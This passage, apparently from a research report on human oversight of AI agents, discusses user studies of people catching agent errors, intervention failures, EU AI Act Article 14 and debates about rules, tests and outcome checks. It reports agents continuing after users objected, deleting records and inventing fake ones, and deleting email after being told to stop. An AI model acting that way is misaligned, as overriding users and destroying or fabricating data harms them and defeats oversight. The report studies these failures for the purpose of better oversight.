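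The third study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, tested a new interface based on the specification. People located errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), and people who missed errors were more confident in the agent. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The time saved is still useful to an overseer with many tasks to check, provided they don't check less carefully.

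In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote Python code. Each person completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it had an error that an automatic check caught; and in two, it had a defect that the check missed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%, and were usually confident about the ones they missed. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57%, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing how to do the task may therefore matter more than being used to the tool, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the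 extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after the failure, but in 1 of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained significant after adjusting for difficulty. The difference suggests people relax quickly when an agent seems to be working well.

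Dissanayake and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the agent's behavior, so their study can't show whether better predictions would have helped. A programmer who had read in a summary of the agent's habits that it often mishandles refunds might know to look there, but only if they remembered the warning while the check was showing a pass.

### When there is no time to intervene

Even an accurate prediction is of little use if the person can't act on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 failures between people and agents by what went wrong. In 60, nobody could intervene in time because the agent acted faster than a person could react or didn't pause for approval before an important step. In another 42, people recognised the problem but failed to regain control. In 25 of these, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected. All the cases are failures,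 so they don't show how often intervention works.

When an agent acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, its overseer needs to predict before it starts what kinds of action it might take, so that they can forbid some and require approval for others. Predicting its exact next move while it runs would come too late to stop it.

People also intervene for reasons other than faults. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a 2026 study of why people step in, participants corrected mistakes and helped with awkward web pages, but also interrupted when an agent went against preferences they hadn't mentioned. Someone who asked for toothpaste might name a brand only after seeing the agent choose another. If they had predicted that choice, they could have named the brand at the start. But some people may not know what they want until they see an option they dislike.

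### What European law asks of overseers

In the European Union, human oversight of certain AI systems will be a legal requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in employment, education and access to essential services. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to

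- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Article doesn't require overseers to predict individual actions or reach a particular score on a test of understanding. But they need some idea of what to expect in order to notice unexpected performance. A company could use action prediction as evidence that its overseers understand the system, though the experiments with meals and *Minecraft* suggest it should also test whether they catch errors and intervene well.

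These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

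### Do overseers need to predict the agent at all?

Some critics think that better human understanding is the wrong priority. Kida Huang's student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) argues that oversight often happens at the wrong level. People authorise a task, but the system asks them to approve single operations, and the harm comes from the combined outcome of many operations. An overseer could approve 47 reasonable steps without realising where they lead. In one incident the essay describes, an agent made by Replit worked acceptably for eight days, then deleted 1,206 records and invented thousands of fake ones. In another, a researcher correctly understood that an agent was deleting her email and told it to stop, but it continued until she shut down the process herself.

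On this view, Article 14 is too vague because it doesn't specify whether people should oversee operations, tasks or outcomes. Kida Huang favours checking outcomes and cites a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task only if a program can verify the result.

A simple restriction can work well in the cost example. Suppose all 10 dangerous states and 40 of the ordinary ones involve deleting a file. A rule that blocks every deletion would miss no dangers and cause 40 needless interventions, for a cost of 40, compared with 348.5 for people who have read summary B. The rule doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do in a particular state, and it isn't affected by fatigue.

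But somebody had to foresee that the danger lay in deletions. If five of the dangerous states involve overwriting files instead, the rule misses them and the cost rises to 540, more than with summary B. A summary showing that the agent tends to overwrite files would let the overseer extend the rule. To write such rules, people need to predict kinds of failure, which they can do before the agent starts work. They would still need judgement if the rule were written in formal logic, because people are poor at spotting what a logical specification permits.

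Direct testing can replace prediction for some decisions. If an agent fails in 1% of states, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests on randomly chosen states. A company that wants to know whether the failure rate is below 1% can therefore run the tests without anyone forming a mental model of the agent. The calculation holds only if the agent meets the same mix of states in use as in testing. Someone still needs some idea of what the agent's behaviour depends on to judge whether a new hospital or customer will bring different states, and whether the difference matters.

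Checking outcomes has a similar limit. A program can verify that code passes its tests or that a database still has all its records, but it is harder to verify that an agent has chosen a good hotel or written a fair reference. In the first study of Magentic-UI, people changed their goals as they saw partial results, and sometimes accepted answers with small errors as good enough. A check written in advance would have enforced criteria the users no longer held.

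The argument for prediction is therefore strongest where rules and tests leave gaps. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that handing a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. The remedies they discuss include limits on an agent's tools and tasks, and rules for transferring control that account for how long a person needs to respond. If the agent asks for approval only at a few important steps, an overseer may have time to consider the consequences of approving. A policy summary could help with that decision, particularly if it described how the agent had behaved after similar approvals.
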